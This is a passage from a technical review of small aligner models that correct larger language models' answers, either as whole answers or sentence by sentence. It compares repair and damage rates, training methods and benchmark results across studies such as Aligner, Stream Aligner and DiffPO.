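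Research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answers, uses the same two rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to predict the effect of repeated correction. If the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches g ÷ (g + b) from any starting point, so the break-even point is also the limit. In the illustration, an upstream accuracy of 50% would rise to 57.5%, then 63.1%, then 67.3%, and level off at 80%. An accuracy of 95% would fall towards the same 80%. The predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of self-correction in tests on eight models and eight datasets. Running an aligner several times therefore can't make up for a high damage rate.

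*DeepCritic* shows how much training alone can change these rates in a 7B critic. With comments from the trained critic, the 72B upstream model repaired 30% of its wrong answers and lost 2.6% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at about 92%. Before that training, the same 7B model had a repair rate of 7% and a damage rate of 3.1%. Its break-even point was about 69%, below the upstream model's accuracy of 77%, so its comments lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

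A hypothetical larger aligner might repair 40% of wrong answers and spoil 2% of right ones. At an upstream accuracy of 50%, it would finish 11.5 points ahead of the small aligner in the illustration, mostly because it repairs more wrong answers. At 95%, it would finish 3.9 points ahead, mostly because it spoils fewer right ones. To replace a larger aligner behind a strong upstream model, a small one therefore mainly needs to avoid spoiling right answers.

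Assuming constant rates is a simplification. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the repair rate falls as the upstream model improves, because its remaining errors are harder to detect. If the illustrative aligner repaired only 10% of the wrong answers from the 80% model, final accuracy would be 78% instead of 80%. An aligner tested on a weak upstream model can therefore perform worse than expected on a strong one, even if its damage rate stays the same.

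### Whether the benefit levels off

The benefit of using a larger aligner has to level off somewhere, because an aligner can't improve an answer that is already right. This can happen at a small size. In the refusal tests, an 8B guard does almost no better than a 0.6B one. Whether a small aligner can replace a large one depends on where the benefit levels off for a particular task and upstream model.

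Even if two aligners of different sizes perform equally well in one test, size may still matter in others. Zhou and colleagues compared each checker's balanced accuracy with its own ability to solve problems. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, it stopped rising at about 65%, so a strong and a weak checker could look equally accurate. On easy problems, it rose steadily at first, then much faster once a checker could solve about 90% of them. A researcher who tested two aligners only on hard problems might conclude that size makes no difference, which would be wrong for medium problems.

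Published comparisons of aligner sizes are similarly mixed. Lou and colleagues find almost no difference between 8B and 70B aligners with one upstream model, but with a smaller upstream model, the gain from an 8B aligner is nearly twice that from a 2B aligner. Ji and colleagues report average reasoning gains that are still rising with aligner size at 13B.

Curves can also flatten because of the training data. If aligners of every size learn from the same corrections, a larger one may have nothing more to learn from them. With better data, the larger aligner might again outperform the small one, which would then no longer be a replacement.

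### Larger models in the training data

Small aligners learn to correct answers with help from larger models. Stream Aligner's training corrections came from GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, and Aligner's came from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. Stream Aligner doesn't need a large second model when it answers, but part of the reliance on large models' capabilities has moved to training.

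Other small models that do well also relied on larger models for training data. In *DeepCritic*, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct helped write the 4,500 critiques used in the first stage of training, and the best version then learned from another 40,700 examples with human labels. Several Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, voted on labels for Qwen3Guard's training data.

A small aligner could still replace a large one, because replacement concerns only the model that runs at deployment. But the source of the corrections matters for explaining why a small aligner works. The aligner may be drawing out knowledge that the upstream model already had, as Lou and colleagues argue, or it may have learned to imitate GPT-4's corrections. Training an aligner only on corrections from a model weaker than the upstream model would help separate these explanations, because imitation of a stronger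 model could not account for any gains that remained.

The reliance also returns whenever the task changes, because new rules require new corrections. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs fairly high-quality data and that small aligners struggle with very difficult inputs unlike those in training.

Recent work suggests that the largest available model isn't always the best source of training data. *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynthSelf, a method for teaching new skills to models with 0.5B to 3B parameters. The paper uses "aligner" in a different sense, for a model that rewrites training examples. This aligner is larger than the model being trained and plays no part when the trained model answers questions. It receives a question with a good answer and restates the answer in its own words.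 SynthSelf discards any rewrite that changes the final result.

Koh and colleagues compared four rewriters. The two smaller rewriters and all the models being trained came from the Qwen2.5 family. The scores are averages over three trained models.

| Rewriter | Chemistry score | Tool-use score | Accuracy of tool-use rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 55.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.1% | 60.1% | 81.8% |
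| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.1% | 50.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.8% | 56.0% | 99.3% |

The best score on each task came from a rewriter in the same family as the trained models. On tool use, the two larger rewriters produced more accurate rewrites but no better results. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the wording of same-family text, which is closer to what the small model would have written, so learning from it disturbs the model less. The smaller rewriters also used 63 to 77% less computation on average.

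The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the larger rewriters also came from a different family or generation. A 32B rewriter from the Qwen2.5 family would have been a cleaner test. The rewriters also started from good answers, and GPT-4o had written the chemistry ones. A strong model still supplied the reasoning, and a smaller one made it easier to learn. Developers might prepare an aligner the same way, by having a mid-sized model from the aligner's family restate a strong model's corrections. Koh and colleagues did not try this, and someone would still have to supply the right corrections first.

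## Correcting the whole answer

In whole-answer correction, the user reads only what the aligner writes, so a small aligner's limits should be easiest to see here. The best-known method of this kind is Aligner, which Ji and colleagues published in 2024. At least four other groups have compared it with their own methods, and some of their results contradict the original ones.

### How Aligner learns to correct

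Each training example is a triple of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions, had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Llama 2 Chat answer them, and produced 50,000 triples. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. Original answers that already met the guidelines stayed unchanged, and these probably make up the rest.

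GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were told to change as little as possible, add no outside information and leave harmless answers alone. The corrected answer is therefore an edit of the original and usually shares much of its text.

Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the aligner sees the original answer as well as the question. It learns to predict the corrected answer token by token:

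aligner loss = average of −log P_aligner(correction | question, draft)

The developer wants the two models together to produce good answers, and this loss covers only one of them. A short derivation connects the two. The system can arrive at a given correction from any draft that the upstream model might write, so its probability of producing that correction is a sum over all possible drafts. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the draft in the training data:

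P_system(correction | question) ≥ P_aligner(correction | question, draft) × P_upstream(draft | question)

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log P_system(correction | question) ≤ −log P_aligner(correction | question, draft) − log P_upstream(draft | question)

The left side is the loss a developer would minimise when fine-tuning the whole system on corrected answers. Only the first term on the right depends on the aligner, so training the aligner lowers an upper bound on this loss without requiring access to the upstream model's weights.

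Suppose the upstream model writes draft A 60% of the time and draft B 40% of the time, and the aligner turns A into the right correction with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. The system then produces the right correction with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Draft A alone contributes 0.30, which is a lower bound on the total. If training on draft A raises the aligner's probability of correcting it from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower bound rises to 0.48.

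The guarantee is very weak for real answers. If each token of a 300-token draft has a probability of 0.7, that exact draft has a probability of about 1 in 10^46. The bound is even weaker for an upstream model that writes unlike the models in the training data. It shows that minimising the aligner's loss is sensible, but only experiments can show whether an aligner trained on Alpaca-7B's drafts can improve GPT-4's.

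Before learning to correct, the aligner goes through a warm-up stage in which it learns to copy, using training examples that have the original answer in place of the correction. Ji and colleagues tried using 2% to 50% of the data for this stage and found that it improved the final results. They report the greatest benefit with between 10,000 and 50,000 copying examples and say that the best share is hard to determine. An aligner that copies by default should have a lower damage rate, because it changes an answer only where later training has taught it to.

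They also found a pattern in the 7B Aligner's internal states that separates copying from correcting. When they strengthened the pattern, the aligner rewrote more of the draft, roughly in proportion, and when they weakened it, the aligner copied more. The difference appeared mostly in the early layers. They take this simple mechanism as a sign that small models can learn to correct strong ones. The experiment shows that the aligner has a general setting for how much to change, but choosing the right parts to change is a separate skill.

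### Gains at three sizes

Ji and colleagues trained aligners with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and paired each with 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama2-70B-Chat. These models are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They tested the pairs on four datasets. For two of these, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, they used 700 questions each that invite harmful answers. The third, DialogSum, consists of conversations to summarise, which they used as a test of reasoning. The fourth contains messages from people in emotional situations. The table shows the average win-rate gain over the 11 upstream models.

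| Measure | 2B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, two safety datasets | 21.6% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| Helpfulness, same two datasets | 17.9% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| Helpfulness, DialogSum | 36.4% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Empathy | 66.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

On harmlessness, the 2B aligner performs nearly as well as the 13B one. Counting draws as half a win, the 2B aligner has a win rate of 60.8% against the uncorrected answers, and the 13B aligner has 63.0%. On DialogSum, the rates are 68.2% and 79.9%, a gap of almost 12 points that would matter to most developers.

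The 2B aligner started from Google's Gemma and the 7B and 13B aligners from Meta's Llama 2, so the step from 2B to 7B changes both the size and the model family. Only the step from 7B to 13B isolates size, and nearly doubling the aligner's size there made little difference. Harmlessness rose by 2.2 points, DialogSum by 4.6 and empathy by 3.1, while helpfulness on the safety datasets fell by 1.7.

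The averages conceal large differences between upstream models, as the results for GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat on the two safety datasets show.

| Upstream model | Measure | 2B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 28.9% | 26.9% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 10.3% | 17.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | Harmlessness | 6.4% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | Helpfulness | 19.6% | −0.7% | 8.5% |

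GPT-4 often refused to answer these questions, and the aligners added explanations and alternatives. The larger aligners gained more in helpfulness and less in harmlessness, perhaps because they added more. With Llama2-70B-Chat, the smallest aligner had the best result on both measures. Each figure has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so the differences in harmlessness for that model could be chance, but a 20-point gap in helpfulness is too large for that. The 2B aligner comes from a different model family, which may explain the gap. A developer could not have predicted the best aligner for this upstream model from size alone.

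The paper's best-known figure, a 68.9% average improvement in helpfulness with the 7B aligner, is the mean of its DialogSum and empathy results. On the safety datasets, helpfulness improved by 21.9%. The harmlessness figure quoted beside the 68.9% also comes from the safety datasets. The 17.5% that the paper reports for GPT-4's helpfulness does too, so comparing it with 68.9% would be misleading.

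Some of the gain in helpfulness probably comes from length. Correction lengthened the answers of all three API models. GPT-4's became 61% longer and Claude 2's more than tripled in length, and Claude 2 also had the largest helpfulness gains on the safety datasets at all three aligner sizes. Ji and colleagues point out that many corrected answers were no longer than the originals. This is true of most of the open models, and Llama2-70B-Chat's answers became 26% shorter. On AlpacaEval, which can adjust for length, the 2B aligner still improved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, but by much less, from 55.0% to 58.3%.

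The aligners barely improved strong models on tasks that required correct content. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 gained about 0.1% with either the 2B or the 7B aligner, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained less than 0.4%. The 2B aligner could replace the 7B one for these models only because neither helped much. Weaker upstream models gained more, with Llama2-7B-Chat improving by 9.6% with the 2B aligner and 12.8% with the 7B one. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all three aligners made GPT-4's answers very slightly less reliable.

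### Changing style and changing content

A simple model of what alignment changes accounts for this pattern. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, represent a language model's output as the sum of a content part and several style parts:

output = content + (weight 1 × style 1) + (weight 2 × style 2) + …

Content is much harder to learn than a style such as politeness, because it requires knowledge of the world. A model that answers questions politely has to learn both, but an aligner receives the content in the draft and has to learn only how to shift the style.

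A small simulation illustrated this, with a complicated function as the content and a fixed shift for each style. Five hundred examples were enough for a simple statistical method to learn the shift, but far too few to learn the content. This result follows from the assumption that alignment changes only style. The model is useful mainly for predicting that small aligners should fail on corrections that require knowledge.

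Ngweta and colleagues tested small aligners on three kinds of correction. Falcon-40B, an open model, generated about 100,000 training examples for each kind, following written principles and five worked demonstrations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the corrected answer to Llama-2-70B's original on their own test questions.

| Aligner | GPT-2 Large (0.8B) | Pythia (1.4B) | RedPajama (3B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
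|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 63.0% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| Helpfulness | 72.4% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 44.0% | 45.4% | 49.1% | 52.1% |

As predicted, even the smallest aligner improved ethics and helpfulness, but three of the four aligners made factual accuracy worse and the fourth barely improved it. Ngweta and colleagues acknowledge that correcting invented facts may need more powerful aligners.

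Win rates rise from left to right in every row. The paper describes this as an improvement with size, but the last step, from RedPajama to Phi-2, is to a slightly smaller model. Phi-2 is newer and performs better for its size, and it gained 3 to 4 points on each measure. As with error-checking in mathematics, the quality of the starting model can matter as much as the number of parameters.

They also compared their aligners with the 7B Aligner of Ji and colleagues, using Llama-2-70B as the upstream model. GPT-4 preferred the answers corrected by the Phi-2 aligners 64.6% of the time on their own test questions, but only 39.1% of the time on BeaverTails, which Ji and several co-workers built. Each group's aligner won on questions similar to its own training data, so a 2.7B aligner could replace a 7B one on familiar questions but fall well short on others.

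### Deciding which answers to correct

An aligner can do less damage if a separate model first checks whether an answer needs correcting. Ngweta and colleagues use small classifiers, which they call inspectors, to score each answer from 0 to 1 for ethics, helpfulness and factual accuracy. An aligner rewrites the answer only if the score for the quality it corrects is below 0.5. The inspectors score the text again after each rewrite, because fixing one fault can also remove another.

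In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) built the decision whether to correct an answer into the aligner. Their 2B aligner, based on IBM's Granite model, first states whether an answer is harmful and rewrites it only if it is. They compared it with the 7B Aligner and a 7B ethics aligner from Ngweta and colleagues, using the untuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B as upstream models.

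The smallest aligner had the highest win rate. On BeaverTails, a panel of three judge models preferred its corrections over the original answers 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the 7B Aligner and 63.3% for the ethics aligner. The 99.6% probably covers only the answers that the aligner flagged as harmful, because a rate that high would be hard to reach if unchanged answers were included. If so, it measures how well the aligner rewrites the harmful answers it detects, without counting the ones it misses.

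A second test measured how harmful the system's output still was. It used 313 forbidden requests and scored each response from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible).

| Upstream model | No aligner | Granite 2B | Aligner 7B | Ethics 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

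On average, the 2B aligner left about three times as much harm as the 7B Aligner, even though its win rate was higher. The 2B aligner's weakness is in detecting harm. On BeaverTails, it flagged 67% of the harmful answers, and 92% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The 7B Aligner substantially changed about 79 to 85% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of the answers it changed had been harmless. When users disguised their requests with simple codes such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, the 2B aligner barely reduced harm, while the 7B Aligner still reduced it noticeably.

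The aligners differ in training as well as size, so a 7B aligner with the same yes-or-no step might be equally cautious. The 2B aligner was faster and used less memory. With Llama 3 8B on BeaverTails, it corrected a batch of 16 answers in 12.9 seconds and used up to 13 GB of memory, while the 7B Aligner took 20.0 seconds and used up to 38 GB.

### Tests in which Aligner made answers worse

Two groups developing rival methods found that Aligner made the answers of good upstream models worse. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Residual Alignment Model, tests Aligners with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives length-controlled win rates, judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, the opponent is a version of GPT-4, which is why the scores are so low. In the helpfulness test, the opponent is the answer people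 preferred in an Anthropic dataset. "Lightly tuned" refers to a raw model with just enough fine-tuning to hold a conversation.

| Test and upstream model | Upstream alone | With Aligner | Small model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B, lightly tuned | 7.7% | 2.5% (1B) | 1.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B, after SFT | 8.6% | 2.8% (1B) | 1.4% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 8B, after DPO | 68.0% | 55.3% (1B) | 56.1% |
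| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 14B, lightly tuned | 12.5% | 12.8% (3B) | 11.7% |
| Helpfulness, Qwen 14B, after DPO | 74.5% | 60.1% (3B) | 62.8% |

The last column shows results for a model of the aligner's size that answers the questions itself. It was fine-tuned with SFT for AlpacaEval 2 and with DPO for the helpfulness tests. With one exception, the corrected answers are much closer to this model's level than to the upstream model's. In both helpfulness tests they are slightly worse than the small model's answers, so the upstream model contributed nothing that the judge could detect. If a small aligner works by preserving the upstream model's knowledge, these aligners failed to preserve it.

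The exception is the lightly tuned Qwen 14B with the 3B Aligner, which gained 0.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. The paper reports a few other small gains, all for Qwen 14B with the 3B Aligner. The largest was 3.2 points, when a Qwen model judged summaries from the version after SFT. When GPT-4 judged the same summaries, the result was a loss of more than 10 points.

The Residual Alignment Model's developers offer two explanations. One is that a small aligner relies on its own few parameters, tends to repeat itself and loses track of long texts. The other applies to Anthropic's dataset, which pairs answers people preferred with answers they rejected. The aligner learned from the rejected answers as drafts, but in use it received quite different drafts from a good upstream model.

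This second explanation is also a defence of Aligner. In the main recipe of Ji and colleagues, a correction is a light edit of the draft, so the aligner learns to keep most of the text. Preferred and rejected answers, however, are usually separate texts, so an aligner trained on them learns to write a new answer. That would explain why the results resemble those of a small model working alone.

The defence is only partly convincing. Ji and colleagues also trained Aligners on existing preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and report that the corrected answers of Alpaca-7B beat those of Alpaca-7B after RLHF or DPO. They present this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on their own data. The upstream model may explain the difference in results. Alpaca-7B was weak, so an aligner had few good answers to make worse, while an 8B Llama model after DPO is much better. The rejected answers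 also can't explain the losses on AlpacaEval 2, because the training data for that test contained none.

*DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar losses on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10. Aligner reduced the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 6.8 to 4.8 and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.8% to 32.5%. A reward model's score for harmlessness rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.96. *MetaAligner* (2024) describes a corrector that takes a list of goals as part of its input and learns from pairs of weaker and stronger answers. In the *DiffPO* tests, it reduced the MT-Bench score to 4.5 and the win rate to 20.8%.

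Ji and colleagues reported an average gain of 14.4% on MT-Bench for the 7B aligner, but they used upstream models from 2023. The two results can both be true if the aligner now does more damage than repair. The repair-and-damage model predicts this when the upstream model improves and the aligner stays the same.

Chen and colleagues propose a corrector trained on six answers to each question, ranked by a reward model. It learns to turn any of the lower five into the best one. To save time, it guesses a block of up to 256 tokens at once and then revises them all together, instead of generating them one at a time. The team trained one version from Llama 3 8B Instruct and another from Gemma 2 9B.

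| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.8 | 36.8% |
| With the 8B corrector | 7.0 | 36.4% |
| With the 9B corrector | 7.4 | 55.8% |

The 19-point difference between the 8B and 9B correctors is too large to be plausibly explained by one billion extra parameters. The 8B corrector started from the same model that had written the drafts, so it had little to add, whereas the Gemma model behind the 9B corrector probably already wrote better answers. Chen and colleagues report that the 9B corrector also improves the answers of Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, which they regard as a weak model supervising stronger ones. Having the 9B corrector answer the questions without a draft would show how much of the improvement depends on the upstream model.

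### Asking the upstream model to correct itself

An upstream model that can revise its own draft can correct the whole answer without a second model. Ji and colleagues compared the 7B Aligner with two methods of self-revision. In one, the upstream model revises its answer according to written principles, using prompts from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In the other, called self-critique, it looks for faults in its answer and then revises it. The table shows win-rate gains over the unrevised answers.

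| Upstream model | Measure | Written principles | Self-critique | Aligner 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |
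| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | 5.0% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |

The aligner was best on both measures only for the two 7B models, Alpaca2-7B and Beaver-7B. For GPT-4, both kinds of self-revision improved helpfulness more than the aligner did. Models have since become much better at revising their work, so a similar comparison today would probably be less favourable to a 7B aligner.

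Self-revision uses more computation than a small aligner. In the worked example with a 70B upstream model, a 7B aligner adds 18%. Having the 70B model write a second 400-token answer adds 80%, even if the question and draft stay in its cache and it doesn't have to process them again. A written critique adds more. But self-revision needs no extra weights in memory and no training data.

Another alternative is to generate several answers and keep the best. Ji and colleagues report that on the two safety datasets, Aligner's corrected answers beat the best of five by an average of 13 points on helpfulness, and the best of ten by 16 points. The lead should have shrunk with more candidates, so their selection method may not have been picking better answers.

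A developer could also use the memory for a larger upstream model. Llama2-7B-Chat with a 7B Aligner has about as many parameters in total as Llama2-13B-Chat, and it performed better on the two safety datasets. Llama2-13B-Chat with a 13B Aligner was slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat but had little more than a third of the parameters. These comparisons favour the aligner, but both datasets consist of the kind of questions it was trained on.

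### Fine-tuning the upstream model on corrected answers

If the upstream model's weights are available, a developer can use an aligner before deployment. The aligner corrects a large set of answers once, and the developer fine-tunes the upstream model on the corrected answers. Users then get answers from a single model at no extra deployment cost.

Ji and colleagues tried this with answers from Alpaca-7B and corrections by their aligners. Supervised fine-tuning trained the upstream model to write the corrected answers, while RLHF and DPO trained it to prefer each corrected answer to the original. The table gives average win-rate gains on the two safety datasets.

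| Upstream model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SFT | 14.0% | 63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | 62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | 57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | SFT | 28.4% | 59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | 21.6% | 43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | 68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | SFT | 8.2% | 61.6% |

Harmlessness improved greatly in every case, but helpfulness fell in three of the seven. Ji and colleagues say the models had become too cautious and gave answers with little information. They add that harmlessness is easier to improve because a model can just refuse. A gain of −51.3% means a judge preferred the original model's answers about three times as often as the new ones.

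With the 7B Aligner alongside it, Alpaca-7B gained 36.6% in helpfulness and 58.9% in harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers matched the aligner on harmlessness but gained less than half as much in helpfulness. A developer who fine-tunes this way saves the cost of the second model but, at least in this case, gives up some of the benefit.

Repeating the process may help. Ji and colleagues ran three rounds of RLHF and DPO on a 7B model, with a newly trained aligner correcting the model's current answers before each round. Helpfulness rose in every round and the model became safer, while the usual procedure improved only helpfulness. They attribute this to the training data, which stayed close to the model's own answers at the time.

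Current models can produce such corrections cheaply. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. It compares rewriting harmful medical advice in a training set with deleting it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, wrote the replacements. It had to keep the original format and tone, stay within 25% of the original length, and give real advice instead of a referral to a doctor. On a scale where 100 is the worst advice, the average score fell from 81.0 to 1.7, and only 0.8% of the rewrites scored above 50. The length limit is a useful precaution that Aligner's training data lacked. These scores measure the quality of the rewrites, and a model trained on them may behave differently.

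### Building the corrector into the upstream model

A more recent design keeps a separate corrector but stores it as a small addition to the upstream model. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters, which are sets of extra weights that modify a model's calculations when active. An adapter typically has less than 1% as many parameters as the model. One adapter, the router, checks a finished answer for six kinds of harm, such as social bias or violence. If it detects one, the system activates the adapter for that kind of harm and the model rewrites its answer. Otherwise, the user gets the original.

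Ordinary adapters change how the model processes every token, so the model has to reprocess the whole conversation whenever the system switches one on. Campbell and colleagues use adapters that affect only the tokens after a special marker, so they can immediately reuse everything cached before the marker from the first answer. In a conversation of several turns, the time to the first token of a correction stayed constant, while with ordinary adapters it grew with the length of the conversation.

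In this design, each adapter for the 70B upstream model in the worked example would take less than 1.4 GB, compared with 4 GB for a separate 2B aligner. But the corrector runs at the full size of the upstream model, so rewriting an answer adds 80% to the computation instead of 5%. If only one answer in twenty needs rewriting, the average increase falls to about 4%, plus a little for the router. The design also requires access to the upstream model's weights, and these savings disappear when an adapter made for one model corrects another model's answers.

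Even small routers detected harms well. With Granite 3.3 as the upstream model, the 2B and 8B routers both classified harms with F1 scores above 80% on three datasets, and the 2B router matched or beat an untrained 12B Gemma model. The trained correctors were less impressive. Two judge models compared the rewritten answers with the harmful originals, and ordinary Granite models given only a prompt to remove the harm did about as well. For these faults, a model that already follows instructions well may not need training as a corrector.

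In these newer tests by Azmat and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Campbell and colleagues, the strongest upstream model was GPT-4o, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026.

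## Correcting sentence by sentence

Sentence-level correction leaves more of the work to the upstream model, which continues from each corrected sentence. Stream Aligner is the main example, and its tests are the source of the claim that a 2B aligner can match a 70B one.

### Training and generation

Each of Stream Aligner's training examples has four parts: a question, the answer so far (the prefix), the next sentence as the upstream model drafted it, and a corrected version of that sentence. The aligner learns to predict the correction:

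loss = average of −log P_aligner(corrected sentence | question, prefix, draft sentence)

Aligner's loss has no prefix, because that method corrects a complete draft.

To collect examples, Lou and colleagues had five open models, from Alpaca-7B to Llama3-70B-Instruct, write answers sentence by sentence. They instructed GPT-4 and other large models to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. The conversation questions were 22,495 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, and the mathematics questions were 3,504 problems from the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH.

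The system answers a question one sentence at a time. The upstream model drafts the next sentence, the aligner corrects or copies it, and the system adds the aligner's version to the text. This repeats until the aligner returns nothing or the text reaches a length limit.

Some current services let the upstream model continue a partly written answer, as the method requires. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resumes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from a chosen point with an option that marks supplied text as the start of the model's answer. For Qwen3.8-27B, it sends the tokens directly to SGLang, a program for serving models. If an API can't continue a partly written answer, a developer can only correct whole answers.

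### An early correction in an algebra problem

Lou and colleagues illustrate the method with this problem: if a and b are the roots of x² − 4x + 5 = 0, what is a³ + a⁴b² + a²b⁴ + b³?

The upstream model's first sentence introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of an equation to its coefficients. This is a good start, so the aligner copies it. The second sentence gets the formulas wrong by using a and b for both the roots and the coefficients, and concludes that a + a = b. Without correction, the upstream model builds on this mistake and answers 10. The aligner rewrites the sentence with new letters, stating that the roots a and b of x² − px + q = 0 satisfy a + b = p and ab = q.

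The upstream model can now use a + b = 4 and ab = 5. It rearranges the expression itself:

a³ + a⁴b² + a²b⁴ + b³ = (a + b)(a² − ab + b²) + a²b²(a² + b²)

Since a² + b² = 4² − 2 × 5 = 6, the first part is 4 × (6 − 5) = 4 and the second is 25 × 6 = 150, so the answer is 154. The aligner supplied only a textbook formula, which a small model could plausibly produce, and the upstream model did the rest of the calculation.

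Other corrections need a more capable aligner. One training example asks for the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The draft sentence converts the number to 2989, and the correction works through the conversion again and gets 2485. The aligner has to do all of the arithmetic except the final division. The correction doesn't change the final answer, because both numbers leave a remainder of 5. An aligner trained on such pairs learns to fix sentences but may not learn to recognise which errors matter.

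Early errors often matter. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied 7B and 8B reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They stopped each solution after its first step and made the model answer immediately. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full solution was 40% lower on average. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still between 33% and 43% among problems of similar difficulty.

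Recovering from a mistake also becomes harder as a solution goes on. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed AIME solutions by Qwen3-4B, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the examples shown, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but success dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low. An aligner that acts early can therefore correct a solution that the upstream model could not correct later.

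A bad early correction can do just as much harm. Liao and colleagues gave a 7B model a correct worked solution as its opening step, and it reached the right answer 94.8% of the time. When they changed only the result in that step, by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

An aligner that corrects single sentences must rarely spoil correct ones. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, the upstream model gets each one right 93% of the time, and any wrong sentence ruins the answer. The upstream model then gets 0.93^10, or 48%, of answers right. An aligner that repairs 20% of wrong sentences and spoils 0.5% of right ones raises this to 53%, but one that spoils 2% of right sentences lowers it to 46%. The break-even damage rate is about 1.5%. A whole-answer aligner that repaired 20% of wrong answers could spoil about 21% of right ones and still break even.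 This calculation is too strict, because some errors are harmless and the upstream model can correct others later, but an aligner that checks every sentence still has many more chances to do damage than one that checks the whole answer once.

### The 2B aligner and the 70B Aligner

The comparison behind the replacement claim used Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream model and MATH as the task. Lou and colleagues tested second models of 2, 8 and 70 billion parameters with three methods: Stream Aligner, Aligner and proxy-tuning, which adjusts the probability of each token. They reproduced Aligner and proxy-tuning themselves. Three of the four team members, including Lou, had also worked on Aligner, so they probably implemented it competently.

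Stream Aligner had the largest gain at every size, and its 2B version roughly matched the 70B Aligner. The paper shows the 2B result in a bar chart but doesn't give the number.

This comparison changes the method and the size together, so it can't show that size is unimportant. Suppose Aligner gained 0, 1 and 2 points at the three sizes and Stream Aligner gained 2, 3 and 4. The 2B Stream Aligner would match the 70B Aligner, but a 70B Stream Aligner would gain twice as much as either. The result supports only the narrower claim that a developer already using a 70B Aligner for these problems could switch to a 2B Stream Aligner with little loss.

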